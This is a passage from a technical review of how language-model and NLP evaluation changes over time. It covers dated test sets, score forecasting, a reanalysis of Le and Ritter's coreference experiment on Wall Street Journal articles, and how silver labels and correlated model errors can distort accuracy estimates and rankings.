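Thomas and colleagues did not measure how these pages affect excess loss. If machine-written text is easier to predict, subtracting L(t, t) corrects for that, but not for an unfamiliar style. A model trained on pages from 2020 was not trained on chatbot prose, so its excess loss on pages from 2024 could be higher even if the pages covered the same subjects. Comparisons across late 2022 may therefore overstate how fast human writing goes out of date. Testing this would require removing the suspected pages and retraining the models. The longer trend needs another explanation, because the changes in vocabulary, topics and document length began well before 2022.

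### What twelve dated test sets show

Task scores follow a less regular pattern than loss. Thomas and colleagues assembled 12 datasets of dated examples on subjects such as news, medicine, patents, court decisions and software vulnerabilities. They first tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on two of these datasets. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, both models do better on newer articles. On SCIDOCA, where the task is to identify which paper belongs at each gap in a scientific paragraph, both do worse on newer papers.

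Neither trend measures performance lost to outdated training data, because there is no newer model to compare these two with. The questions in StreamingQA are also at least five years older than the models, so the rising scores cannot be due to text written after the models were trained. Newer questions may be easier, or the training data may contain more about recent events. None of the 12 datasets tests name tagging or coreference.

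In these datasets, recent scores predict future scores better than old ones do. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open-source models and tried to predict each period's score from earlier periods. Six of the 19 are Qwen3 models counted a second time with reasoning mode switched on. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for three prediction methods. It also includes LiveCodeBench, a separate programming test with results for 28 models.

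| Prediction | 12 datasets, next year | 12 datasets, next month | LiveCodeBench, next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Most recent score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

On the 12 datasets, the most recent yearly score is about one point closer to the actual score than the average of all earlier ones. That difference can still change which model looks best. In the worst case, a test of sorting arXiv papers by subject, choosing by historical average gives a Llama model in all 11 years, although a Qwen model does better in 10 of them. Across all datasets, yearly forecasts that account for time roughly halve the share of choices that lose more than two points of accuracy.

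With monthly data, the most recent score predicts scores better than the historical average does, but it picks the best model less often. Most of its advantage in prediction comes from correcting errors that all the models share, such as when a hard month lowers every score, and these corrections do not change the ranking.

Thomas and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep the date of every test example and stop pooling old and new examples into one score. They suggest giving recent examples more weight or fitting a forecast to the scores over time. The forecasts in the study needed at least five years or twelve months of unbroken results. Name tagging on Reuters news has test sets from 1996 and 2020, with none in between, so only the simplest part of the advice applies, which is that the 2020 score is probably the better guide to a tagger's accuracy today.

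They also recommend considering the date when choosing training data, and one of their experiments measures the value of newer labels. They fine-tuned a Llama model to identify the type of flaw behind a software vulnerability, using labelled examples from either all previous years or only the latest year, with the same number in both cases. Recent examples gave higher accuracy on the following year's vulnerabilities in all 20 combinations of year and sample size, by 2.6 points on average.

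Recent data helps less consistently when the text is unlabelled. Models trained on only the last five years of FineWeb usually predicted the next year's web pages and medical abstracts better than models trained on all years so far, but there was no clear difference on arXiv papers. Thomas and colleagues therefore suggest using old text less often instead of discarding it.

### Trying to predict next month's model

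Keeping a model current is expensive if it always needs new training text. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether past versions of a model could be used to build a version suited to the future. They first measured the effect of never updating by comparing a T5 model trained only on news summarisation data from January 2012 with one that they kept training every month. On later months, the January 2012 model's perplexity was about 30% higher, and the gap widened over time.

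This figure is larger than Lazaridou and colleagues' 6% to 16%, but it reflects the amount of training text as well as its recency. The updated model had trained on many more articles, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues gave both of their models the same amount of text. A related test on news articles in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) suggests that more training data helps a language model more than data from exactly the right period. T5's original pre-training text runs to 2019, so even the "2012" model had trained on later web pages, which biases the figure downward.

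Madaan and colleagues then tried three ways to construct a future model without future data. Suppose one of a neural network's millions of parameters was 0.50 last month and is 0.52 now.

- Averaging combines past versions. The average of these two is 0.51.
- Downscaling multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one. With 0.957, the value for the smaller T5 model, 0.52 becomes 0.498. Parameters tend to grow as monthly training continues, and shrinking them may make the model less overconfident.
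- Extrapolation assumes that the latest change will continue. A full step gives 0.54 and a half step gives 0.53.

None of the three methods (averaging, extrapolation and downscaling) consistently beat the latest model. For language modelling and summarisation over the following 12 months, averaging and extrapolation made predictions worse, and downscaling helped slightly. In a yearly version of the summarisation test, downscaling lowered average perplexity over the next two years from 7.58 to 7.56, while extrapolation raised it to 9.27.

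The third news task was to assign topic tags to *HuffPost* headlines from 2012 to 2018. The latest model tagged 70.6% of headlines correctly over the next three years, compared with 68.8% for averaging and 66.3% for extrapolation. Downscaling also scored 70.6%, because the best multiplier on this dataset was 1, which leaves the model unchanged. A model trained on all the headlines up to that point scored 69.4%, so adding older data did not help either.

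Extrapolation failed even when Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose the step size. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative, which means that the parameters should have moved back towards their earlier values. One reason is that many different sets of parameters produce the same predictions in a neural network, so its parameters may not change steadily even if the news does. Extrapolation worked well in an artificial problem with a linear model, where only one set of parameters is right. An earlier method called time vectors had better results, but Madaan and colleagues point out that it relied on future data.

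### Loss and task performance

A language model's loss can be higher on new text without its results on a task being worse. In Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiments, training BERT on a million extra news comments cut its perplexity on political comments from 19.5 to 8.4, but its F1 on the forum task, with 20,000 labelled comments, rose by less than a point. Agarwal and Nenkova cite this study as evidence that large changes in perplexity may bring only small changes in task scores. Their own name taggers did not reliably do worse on newer tweets.

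Li and colleagues' models also differ little on general tests. The model trained only on pages from May 2013 averages 48.5 on 22 tests of knowledge and language understanding, and the one trained on everything up to July 2024 averages 50.6. The old model is therefore still generally capable, but these tests are not tied to any date and don't measure how well it handles new text. Li and colleagues also looked for dated tests that measure accuracy instead of perplexity, but the differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise.

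By contrast, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* found that task scores fall when the pre-training text is either older or newer than the test data, and that fine-tuning does not recover the loss. The effect was stronger in its 1.5-billion-parameter model than in its 20-million-parameter model. This is direct evidence that old pre-training text can harm task performance, though less than old labels do.

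Two experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the results differ because an outdated model cannot recall a fact it never encountered but can still copy an answer from a text it is given. In one, models had to name office-holders in 2019 from memory. Accuracy dropped substantially as the end of the pre-training text moved back from 2019 towards 2012. In the other, models answered 10,000 questions about news stories from 2009 with the story provided. Models trained on news up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 of 47, although a one-year difference is too short to reveal a slow decline.

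Name tagging is closer to the second experiment, because the name is always in the text. The tagger only has to recognise "Ardern" as a person's name, which the surrounding words often make clear. Loss measures how well a model predicts that the next word will be "Ardern", which is harder. For words that were new or newly common in 2018 and 2019, Lazaridou and colleagues' older model had a perplexity of 695 at the first mention in an article and 76 at the second, provided that the first was still within the text the model could use.

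Some names require outside knowledge, such as "Amazon" in a short headline, and coreference can require more. If an article mentions "Ardern" and later "the prime minister" without stating that they are the same person, a system that has never encountered her name has to infer the link from the rest of the story.

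## Coreference on Wall Street Journal articles from 1989, 2019 and 2023

Most of the evidence on how coreference systems handle newer news comes from one small experiment. Le and Ritter compared a rule-based program with three language models on *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989, 2019 and 2023, and concluded that the language models' performance declines less over time. The rule-based program did perform worse on the newer articles, but the age of the text may not be the reason. The experiment also didn't include a system trained for coreference on the old corpus, which is the kind most likely to do worse on newer text.

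Le and Ritter posted the paper in May 2023 and revised it that November. The conference version, *Are Language Models Robust Coreference Resolvers?* (Le and Ritter, 2024), has the same temporal results as the revision, including one figure that does not fit the others.

### Choosing the articles

Each of the three sets has 56 articles. The 1989 set consists of all the Journal articles in the development part of OntoNotes, so it has gold labels. The "2019" set comes from RealNews, a collection of news stories from the web, and its articles date from February 2015 to February 2019. The 2023 set comes from the Journal's website and covers May and June 2023.

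Le and Ritter wanted the newer articles to resemble the old ones in length and in the number of mentions, which are the expressions that a coreference system has to group. For the 2019 set, they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran SpanBERT, the silver annotator, on all 191 Journal articles in RealNews to mark the mentions.
2. They sorted the articles into bins by length, each 500 tokens wide.
3. They divided each bin by number of mentions, in steps of 50.
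4. From each of the resulting groups, they drew as many articles as the 1989 set has in the same group.

For 2023 they collected articles at random "based on document lengths and topics", and they do not describe the procedure further.

The articles were matched only loosely by length. Articles of 510 and 990 tokens fall into the same bin, and the average lengths were 632 tokens for 1989, 858 for 2019 and 688 for 2023. The 191 Journal articles in RealNews amount to less than one a week over four years, a tiny share of what the newspaper published, and they may not be typical of it.

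### Supplying the mentions and scoring the groups

SpanBERT is a language model similar to BERT that is pre-trained to fill in missing phrases. Once fine-tuned on OntoNotes, it finds the mentions in an article and groups them. Its output for all three sets became the silver labels. The 1989 articles also have gold labels.

The systems under test had an easier task because Le and Ritter supplied the mentions, and the systems only had to group them. In the newer articles, these mentions must have come from SpanBERT, since nobody had marked any others. Suppose SpanBERT finds *Microsoft*, *the software giant*, *it*, *Satya Nadella* and *he* in an article, and groups the first three together and the last two together. A system receives the five expressions without the groups, and scores 100 if it produces the same two groups. The measure is again the CoNLL score.

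One of the four systems is dcoref, a Stanford program made up of hand-written rules. The rules form a series of "sieves", which run in order from most to least reliable so that early mistakes do not spread. For example, an early sieve might link two identical full names, and a later one might look for the person that *he* refers to.

The other three are language models that respond to written instructions. InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, 2022) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, 2023) are OpenAI models, and CodeLlama is Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on code. Each model received the article with every mention in brackets and an empty slot after each one, and had to fill each slot with a group number. Le and Ritter left out GPT-4, the best prompted model in their other tests, because it cost more to run.

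### The scores and their variances

The first five columns of numbers are Le and Ritter's. The last is the variance recalculated from the three silver scores alone.

| System | 1989, gold | 1989, silver | 2019, silver | 2023, silver | Published variance | Variance, silver only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dcoref | 72.4 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 66.9 | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 61.9 | 57.4 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 9.1 | 1.2 |
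| InstructGPT | 80.9 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| ChatGPT | 76.8 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 74.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Le and Ritter base their conclusion on the larger drop and larger variance of dcoref. Variance measures how widely a set of scores is spread around its mean. The three silver scores for dcoref have a mean of 67.1 and lie 3.7 above it, 3.5 below it and 0.2 below it, so the variance is

(3.7² + 3.5² + 0.2²) / 2 = 13.0.

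The published variances for dcoref, CodeLlama and InstructGPT come from the same calculation over all four scores, including the one based on gold labels. This counts the 1989 articles twice and treats a change of labels as a change of period. Without the gold score, CodeLlama's variance falls from 9.1 to 1.2. ChatGPT's published variance of 2.5 is probably an error, because its four scores give 1.4.

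With the gold column removed, dcoref is still by far the most variable system, so the conclusion holds, but the correction shows that variance is a poor measure of robustness. CodeLlama now has the lowest variance, but it also has the lowest score in every column, and its scores fall from each period to the next. InstructGPT has a higher variance than CodeLlama only because it does better on the newer articles. Someone choosing a program for today's news would care about the 2023 score and whether scores are rising or falling, and variance doesn't measure either.

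### How much of the change could be chance

Le and Ritter give no confidence intervals for these scores. They ran a significance test only for their main comparison on the OntoNotes test set, by repeatedly rescoring random resamples of the data.

If we assume that a system's score varies from article to article with a standard deviation of about 12 points, its average over 56 articles has a standard error of about 12 / √56, or 1.6 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so differences of less than about 4.5 points could easily be due to which articles happened to be in each set. Under this assumption, only dcoref's 7.2-point drop from 1989 to 2019 is larger than that. Its 3.9-point drop from 1989 to 2023 and all the changes in the other three systems are smaller.

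Comparing systems is more precise, because all four processed the same articles and an unusually hard set should lower every score. The table shows each language model's lead over dcoref on the silver labels, with a minus sign where the model is behind.

| | 1989 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 7.4 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| ChatGPT | 4.5 | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| CodeLlama | −13.4 | −7.9 | −11.6 |
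| Average length in tokens | 632 | 858 | 688 |

All three models improve relative to dcoref on both the 2019 and 2023 articles. This is the best evidence for Le and Ritter's conclusion, but the three gains are not independent, because one bad result for dcoref would produce all of them.

The comparison also makes it unlikely that the results are due to the newer articles having fewer pronouns and more descriptive phrases, such as *the software giant* for Microsoft, which are harder to link. On OntoNotes, with the mentions supplied, dcoref links 77.2% of pronouns and 26.7% of descriptive phrases correctly, compared with 87.6% and 45.5% for InstructGPT. If ten in every hundred references changed from pronouns to descriptive phrases, dcoref would get about five more wrong and InstructGPT about four more. Such a change would lower both systems' scores by similar amounts, but InstructGPT's score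 rose.

### Age, length and familiar text

The dcoref system scores lowest on the 2019 articles and 3.3 points higher on the 2023 articles. If its rules were going out of date, it should score lowest on the newest articles.

The scores fit article length better. As the average length rises from 632 tokens to 688 and 858, dcoref's score falls from 70.8 to 66.9 and 63.6. A longer article contains more earlier expressions that a pronoun or description could refer to, so a program has more chances to pick the wrong one. However, three scores would fall in exactly this order by chance one time in six. Length also doesn't fully explain the drops. If it accounted for the whole drop from 1989 to 2019, dcoref would lose about 3.2 points for every 100 extra tokens. The 2023 articles average 56 more tokens than the 1989 ones, which would lower its score by 1.8 points, but the score fell by 3.9.

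Evidence from other texts is mixed on whether longer documents lower accuracy. In Le and Ritter's results, dcoref scores 72.9 on the OntoNotes test set, where documents average 489 tokens, and 72.4 on Wikipedia articles that average almost 2,000. It scores only 55.4 on novels of a similar length, but fiction differs from news in many other ways. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in 19 languages and groups documents by the distance between the first and last mentions of the same thing. As that distance grows, some of the best systems keep their accuracy, while most of the others get noticeably worse. Longer articles could well lower one system's accuracy but not another's, which would widen the gap between dcoref and InstructGPT even if the articles' date had no effect.

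A simple check would be to compare dcoref's scores on the shorter and longer articles within the 1989 set, where the date is constant and gold labels exist. Le and Ritter do not report this comparison.

Another possible cause is that dcoref's developers may have adjusted its rules to suit OntoNotes, the collection that includes the 1989 articles. Le and Ritter describe dcoref as a system "developed on OntoNotes". In that case, it might do worse on any Journal articles outside the collection, even ones from 1989. Dcoref scores about the same on the OntoNotes test set (72.9) as on a sample of the development set (71.9), which suggests that the rules don't depend on particular documents. But both sets come from the same collection, with the same sources and annotators.

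dcoref uses hand-written rules and did not learn from text, so a mismatch between old training text and newer articles can't explain any decline in its performance on them. Hand-written rules can still age, for instance if they rely on lists of names or job titles. To find out whether that happened here, someone would have to check which rules fail on the newer articles.

### The missing system

SpanBERT is the only system in the experiment known to have learned coreference from OntoNotes, but it also labeled the newer articles, so they cannot be used to test it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning on old labels leads to worse results on new text, which a newsroom with an OntoNotes-trained system would want to know.

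SpanBERT's accuracy on Journal text is known only for the 56 articles from 1989. It scores 74.5 against their gold labels, compared with 79.2 on the whole OntoNotes development set. The 74.5 is not comparable with the scores in the main table because SpanBERT had to find the mentions itself. When Le and Ritter supplied the mentions on the development set, a SpanBERT system scored 91.1.

Using SpanBERT's mentions may also remove some of the hardest references from the test. Suppose a 2023 article refers to someone twice by name and once by a new job title, and SpanBERT does not link the title to the name. SpanBERT outputs only expressions that it has grouped with at least one other, so it omits the title. The systems under test are then not given the title as a mention, and they lose no points for being unable to link it. An older annotation model is most likely to miss references that depend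 on recent knowledge, so this kind of test could underestimate how much harder newer text is.

On the 1989 articles, switching from gold to silver labels lowers ChatGPT's score by 1.5 points, dcoref's by 1.6, InstructGPT's by 2.7 and CodeLlama's by 4.5. The articles are the same, so these drops come from SpanBERT's mentions and groups. The drops differ by up to three points between systems, about as much as most of the changes over time in the table. If SpanBERT makes different mistakes on articles from 2023, the silver scores could shift by similar amounts even if no system's accuracy changed.

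In the 2024 version of the paper, Le and Ritter fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on the OntoNotes training set. With the mentions supplied, the models scored between 91.2 and 93.6 on the development set. Running them on the newer Journal articles could have filled the gap, but Le and Ritter did not do this. A fair test would also have needed gold labels instead of SpanBERT's, since systems trained on the same examples may make some of the same mistakes.

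### Outputs that did not match the article

The language models' scores may also leave out some of their failures. InstructGPT and ChatGPT had to copy the whole article while adding group numbers. Models sometimes drop or repeat words when copying long texts, which can make the group numbers hard to match to the original mentions. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined Le and Ritter's code in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* and found that it discards outputs that do not match the source text and scores only the rest.

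This could matter a lot or very little. When Gan and colleagues used the same whole-document method, counting the failures cut one model's score from about 89 to 59. But on OntoNotes, over 99% of the outputs from fine-tuned models passed Le and Ritter's matching check. InstructGPT and ChatGPT had no such fine-tuning, and Le and Ritter do not report how many of those two models' outputs failed.

If longer articles fail more often, the discarded outputs would come disproportionately from the 2019 set, which has the longest articles. The OpenAI models would then be scored on the easier articles, while dcoref, which does not have to copy text, would be scored on all 56, making the OpenAI models look steadier than they are. This problem should not affect CodeLlama, because Le and Ritter had it fill in one group number at a time and copied the text between mentions for it. CodeLlama also gains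 relative to dcoref in both newer sets, by 5.5 points in 2019 and 1.8 in 2023, so discarded outputs cannot be the whole explanation.

### The 2023 articles as a check on memorisation

Le and Ritter also use the 2023 articles to answer the objection that the models may have memorised the gold labels in OntoNotes. OpenAI does not publish its training data, which may include those labels. A model that had memorised them would score well on the 1989 articles without being good at coreference. The models' training data ended in September 2021, so they cannot have memorised articles from May and June 2023. If memorisation explained the models' scores on the 1989 articles, they should score much lower on the 2023 ones.

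InstructGPT scores 81.7 on the 2023 articles, higher than either of its 1989 scores. ChatGPT scores 74.3, which is 1.0 below its 1989 silver score and 2.5 below its 1989 gold score. Neither model does much worse on the 2023 articles, which is good evidence that they can group mentions in text they have never seen. Le and Ritter add that an earlier attempt to get ChatGPT to reproduce OntoNotes found no sign of memorisation.

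The check is too coarse to detect a small effect. If memorised labels raised a model's score by two or three points on the 1989 articles, slightly easier articles in 2023 could hide the loss of that advantage. The labels also differ, since the 2023 score measures agreement with SpanBERT, whereas the labels a model could have memorised are the gold ones. This part of the experiment is still useful for studying ageing, because the 2023 articles are newer than anything in the OpenAI models' training data, and a gap of almost two years did not noticeably hurt their performance. That gap is still much shorter than the one between OntoNotes and today's news.

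### Where language models stand on coreference now

The models in the experiment are now several generations old. Even at the time, prompted models' coreference scores depended heavily on where the mentions came from. On the OntoNotes test set, GPT-4 scored 88.4 when given the gold mentions and 62.9 when given mentions from dcoref. The best fine-tuned system scored 83.3 without being given any mentions. When asked to list the mentions itself, GPT-4 found 91.5% of the pronouns but only 19.8% of the descriptive phrases. It missed so many partly because what counts as a mention depends on the annotation rules, and Le and Ritter's instructions referred to the OntoNotes rules without spelling them out.

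The wording of the prompt has also made more difference than the date of the text. *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Coreference* (Gan, Poesio and Yu, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a set of dialogues where, according to Le and Ritter, it scored 51.4. With their own prompt, Le and Ritter got 84.7. Some of the difference comes from scoring, because Le and Ritter counted expressions that refer to something mentioned only once. Gan, Liang and colleagues point out that this can change a score by more than 10% on data of this kind. The rest of the difference is probably still larger than any change over time in the Journal experiment.

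Fine-tuned language models have since improved. Gan, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), and both scored about 95 on OntoNotes when given the mentions. The team also solved the copying problem by having the model fill in one group number at a time, as Le and Ritter had done with CodeLlama.

Systems that must find the mentions themselves compete every year in the multilingual competition. *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round with a separate track for large language models. Conventional systems still beat the language models, the best of which was 13 points behind that year and less than three points behind in 2026. The table shows average scores across 27 datasets in the 2026 round.

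| System | Type | CoNLL score |
|---|---|---|
| CorPipeEnsemble | Seven conventional models combined | 77.11 |
| LLM-LatticeNLP | Gemma 3 (27B), fine-tuned | 74.32 |
| Baseline | Multilingual BERT, fine-tuned | 54.54 |
| LLM-Landcore | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 46.19 |

These scores are not comparable with those on OntoNotes, because the competition counts a mention as found if its main word is right. On the English dataset GUM, the top two systems score 77.4 and 76.9.

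Claude Haiku 4.5's low score does not show how well the best models can now do by prompting, because Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current types of model and this version is from 2025. It also had only a description of the task and up to three examples from each dataset to learn that dataset's rules, while the fine-tuned systems had thousands of examples. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, found that the standard datasets define coreference in different ways and rank systems differently. A prompted model can therefore lose points for a reasonable reading of the text that the dataset's annotators would not have chosen.

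Some of the remaining weaknesses have little to do with English news. In *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026), models including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini correctly identified the referents of only 20% to 30% of omitted Chinese pronouns. The prompted Haiku system also did badly on omitted pronouns, which are common in several of the competition's languages but rare in newspaper English.

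None of the 27 datasets in the competition compares old and recent news. The only one that Novák and colleagues single out as useful for studying change over time is in Latin, with texts from the second century BCE to the fourth century CE. Labelling the newer Journal articles by hand would be the most direct way to fill the gap. Together, the 2019 and 2023 sets have about 87,000 tokens, a little under twice the length of the 2020 test set that Liu and Ritter labelled for names. Coreference takes longer to label than names, but with gold labels on those 112 articles, researchers could test SpanBERT itself on newer text.

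## What a score against silver labels shows about accuracy

A score against silver labels depends on the system's accuracy, the annotator's accuracy, and how often the two make the same mistakes. All three can change between old and new text, so a falling silver score is weak evidence that a system does worse on newer text. Gold labels for a few hundred of the new items help a lot, though they save less labelling than one might hope.

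### Agreement when mistakes are independent

Suppose the task has only two classes, such as deciding whether a capitalised word is a person's name. The model under test is right on a share *a* of the items and the annotator on a share *s*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong where the annotator is wrong than anywhere else. They agree when both are right. They also agree when both are wrong, because with two classes there is only one wrong answer to give. So

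agreement = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) start from this formula in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to measure how much more two models agree than their accuracy alone would explain.

Now let the model's accuracy be 0.90 on old and new text alike, while the annotator's falls from 0.95 to 0.85.

- On the old text, agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86.
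- On the new text, it is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78.

The silver score drops by eight points although the model has not changed. A weaker model with an accuracy of 0.70 on both texts would seem to hold up better, because its silver score would fall only from 0.68 to 0.64.

Anyone who knows *s* can solve the formula for the model's accuracy:

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *s*)) / (2*s* − 1).

For the new text this gives (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.90, which is correct. But the calculation requires the annotator's accuracy on the new text, which is usually unknown. Using its accuracy on the old text, 0.95, would give 0.81.

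*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a more general correction for language models that mark other models' answers. It replaces *s* with two rates, the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and estimates both on items that people have also marked. This version allows for a strict or lenient judge, but it still fails if the rates were estimated on old text and have since changed.

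### When the model and the annotator make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption and often a bad one. If a tagger and its annotator both learned from labels made in the 1990s, both may take *Amazon* for a river. Let *w* be the share of items that both get wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

agreement = 1 − (1 − *a*) − (1 − *s*) + 2*w*.

Suppose the accuracy of both falls from 0.95 to 0.85 and they always make the same mistakes. Then *w* rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The model's error rate triples, but its agreement with the silver labels is 1 on both texts, which is a perfect score.

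Most cases lie somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity to link the overlap to the correlation ρ between two models' mistakes:

*w* = (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*) + ρ √[*a*(1 − *a*) *s*(1 − *s*)].

They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for any pair of error rates. The table applies it to the running example, with the model's accuracy at 0.90 in every cell. The correlation of 0.36 is one of the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from the same family.

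| Overlap of mistakes | Silver score, annotator at 0.95 | Silver score, annotator at 0.85 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.10 |
| Independent mistakes | 0.86 | 0.78 | −0.08 |
| Correlation of 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.86 | −0.05 |
| As much as possible | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.36, the first silver score happens to be almost exactly right, because shared mistakes raise it about as much as the annotator's other mistakes lower it. This balance may be different on new text, so a silver score that matches the gold score on old text may not match it on new text.

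### How far accuracy can be from agreement

Even if the overlap is unknown, a system's agreement with the silver labels differs from its accuracy by at most 1 − *s*.

The proof compares two marks for each item. The silver mark is 1 if the model's answer matches the silver label and 0 otherwise, and the gold mark is defined the same way for the gold label. Where the annotator is right, the two labels are identical, so the marks are equal. Where the annotator is wrong, which is a share 1 − *s* of the items, the marks differ by at most 1. Agreement is the average silver mark and accuracy is the average gold mark, so they differ by at most 1 − *s*. This holds for any number of classes and any pattern of mistakes.

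*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the full gap can occur. In a two-class task, if a model is right at least half the time but no more often than the annotator, its silver score can be too high or too low by 1 − *s*.

The margin of error for a change in accuracy between two periods is the sum of the margins for each period. Suppose a silver score falls from 0.87 to 0.80, and the annotator's accuracy is 0.95 on the old text and 0.90 on the new. The model's true accuracy is then between 0.82 and 0.92 on the old text and between 0.70 and 0.90 on the new.

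- The largest possible decline is from 0.92 to 0.70, or 22 points. This happens if the model was right wherever the annotator was wrong on the old text, but repeats all the annotator's mistakes on the new text.
- The largest possible gain is from 0.82 to 0.90, or 8 points, and needs the opposite pattern.

If the mistakes were independent on both texts, the true decline would be about 3.6 points, roughly half the decline in the silver scores. Without any information about how the mistakes overlap, we could be sure that accuracy had fallen only if the silver score fell by more than 15 points (5 + 10).

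### Why the bound does not hold for F1

The proof requires the score to be an average of scores for individual items. F1 is not such an average, so the bound can fail for it. Suppose the sentence is "Ardern spoke on Monday", where the only name is *Ardern*. The annotator marks both *Ardern* and *Monday*, and the tagger marks only *Monday*. The tagger's F1 is 66.7 against the silver labels (precision 100, recall 50) and 0 against the gold label, a gap of 66.7. The annotator's F1 against the gold label is 66.7, so a bound of the same form would allow a gap of at most 33.3.

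The coreference score is built from F1 measures, so the bound does not hold for it either. Putting SpanBERT's 74.5 on the 1989 *Wall Street Journal* articles into the formula therefore does not show that a silver score there is within 25.5 points of the true score. The two-class arithmetic only illustrates what kind of error is possible. The worst case is also far from typical, since Le and Ritter's silver and gold scores for those articles differ by less than five points.

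### How silver labels can reverse a ranking

If the annotator in a two-class task is right more than half the time and its mistakes are independent of the models' mistakes, they shrink the gap between two models but don't change their order. The gap is multiplied by 2*s* − 1, where *s* is the annotator's accuracy, so a true lead of 5 points becomes 4.5 if *s* is 0.95 and 3.5 if it is 0.85.

The order can reverse when mistakes overlap. Suppose the annotator's accuracy is 0.85 and every model under test is right wherever the annotator is right. The models differ only in how many of the annotator's mistakes they avoid. Each mistake that a model avoids costs it a silver point, so its silver score is 1 − (*a* − *s*):

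| True accuracy | Silver score |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely under these conditions. They consider the conditions fairly realistic, because earlier work on image classifiers found that a better classifier tends to be right on nearly everything a worse one gets right.

In a study of ageing, the first row could be a tagger trained on old labels and the last row one trained on recent labels. The old tagger is actually 8 points worse, but it scores 8 points better against silver labels, so a newsroom that trusted the result would keep it. This reversal is more likely when the annotator was trained on the same old labels as the old tagger.

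In practice, silver labels tend to scramble rankings more than reverse them. Dorner and colleagues ranked the ten best models on a large multiple-choice test using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the test right. The order changed a great deal but did not reverse. They point out that leading models often differ by only a few points. To guarantee the right order with no other information, the silver marks would have to match the gold ones more than 99% of the time for every model.

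Oellrich, Collier and colleagues (2015), in *Generation of Silver Standard Concept Annotations from Biomedical Texts*, report a case where silver and gold labels ranked two programs in opposite orders. They ran four programs that find medical concepts in clinical documents, and kept as silver labels whatever at least two of the programs agreed on. When a match anywhere in the right sentence counted, MetaMap had an F1 of 64 on the silver labels and cTAKES had 57. On gold labels, cTAKES had 17 and MetaMap had 7.

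This case is extreme because the silver labels had an F1 of only 27 against the gold ones and came from a vote that included the tested programs. With exact matching, cTAKES was ahead on both sets of labels. But the silver scores alone did not show that the labels were so poor.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

A reversal can happen only if some of the tested systems share the annotator's mistakes. Language models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

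Some of this is probably due to wrong options that would tempt almost any reader. Whatever the cause, a silver score counts the shared mistake as correct.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers at a time as the answer key, as in silver labelling. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially models from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. Silver labels that distort scores in this way can narrow the gaps between systems or reverse their ranking.

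Goel and colleagues found a similar bias when models mark free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found that all nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's.

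Both studies also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. A better annotator makes fewer mistakes, but a strong system under test is more likely to share the ones that remain. The studies used general questions, so the overlap could be larger or smaller in name tagging or coreference.

### Other families and larger panels

Taking the annotator from a different model family gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with classifiers that read a model's internal states, pairing models across families lowered the correlation between mistakes from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The overlap also depends on how many mistakes each model makes, so a less accurate annotator from another family can produce just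 as many shared mistakes. It can also be hard to tell whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated link, gave the same wrong answer on over 99% of the questions both got wrong.

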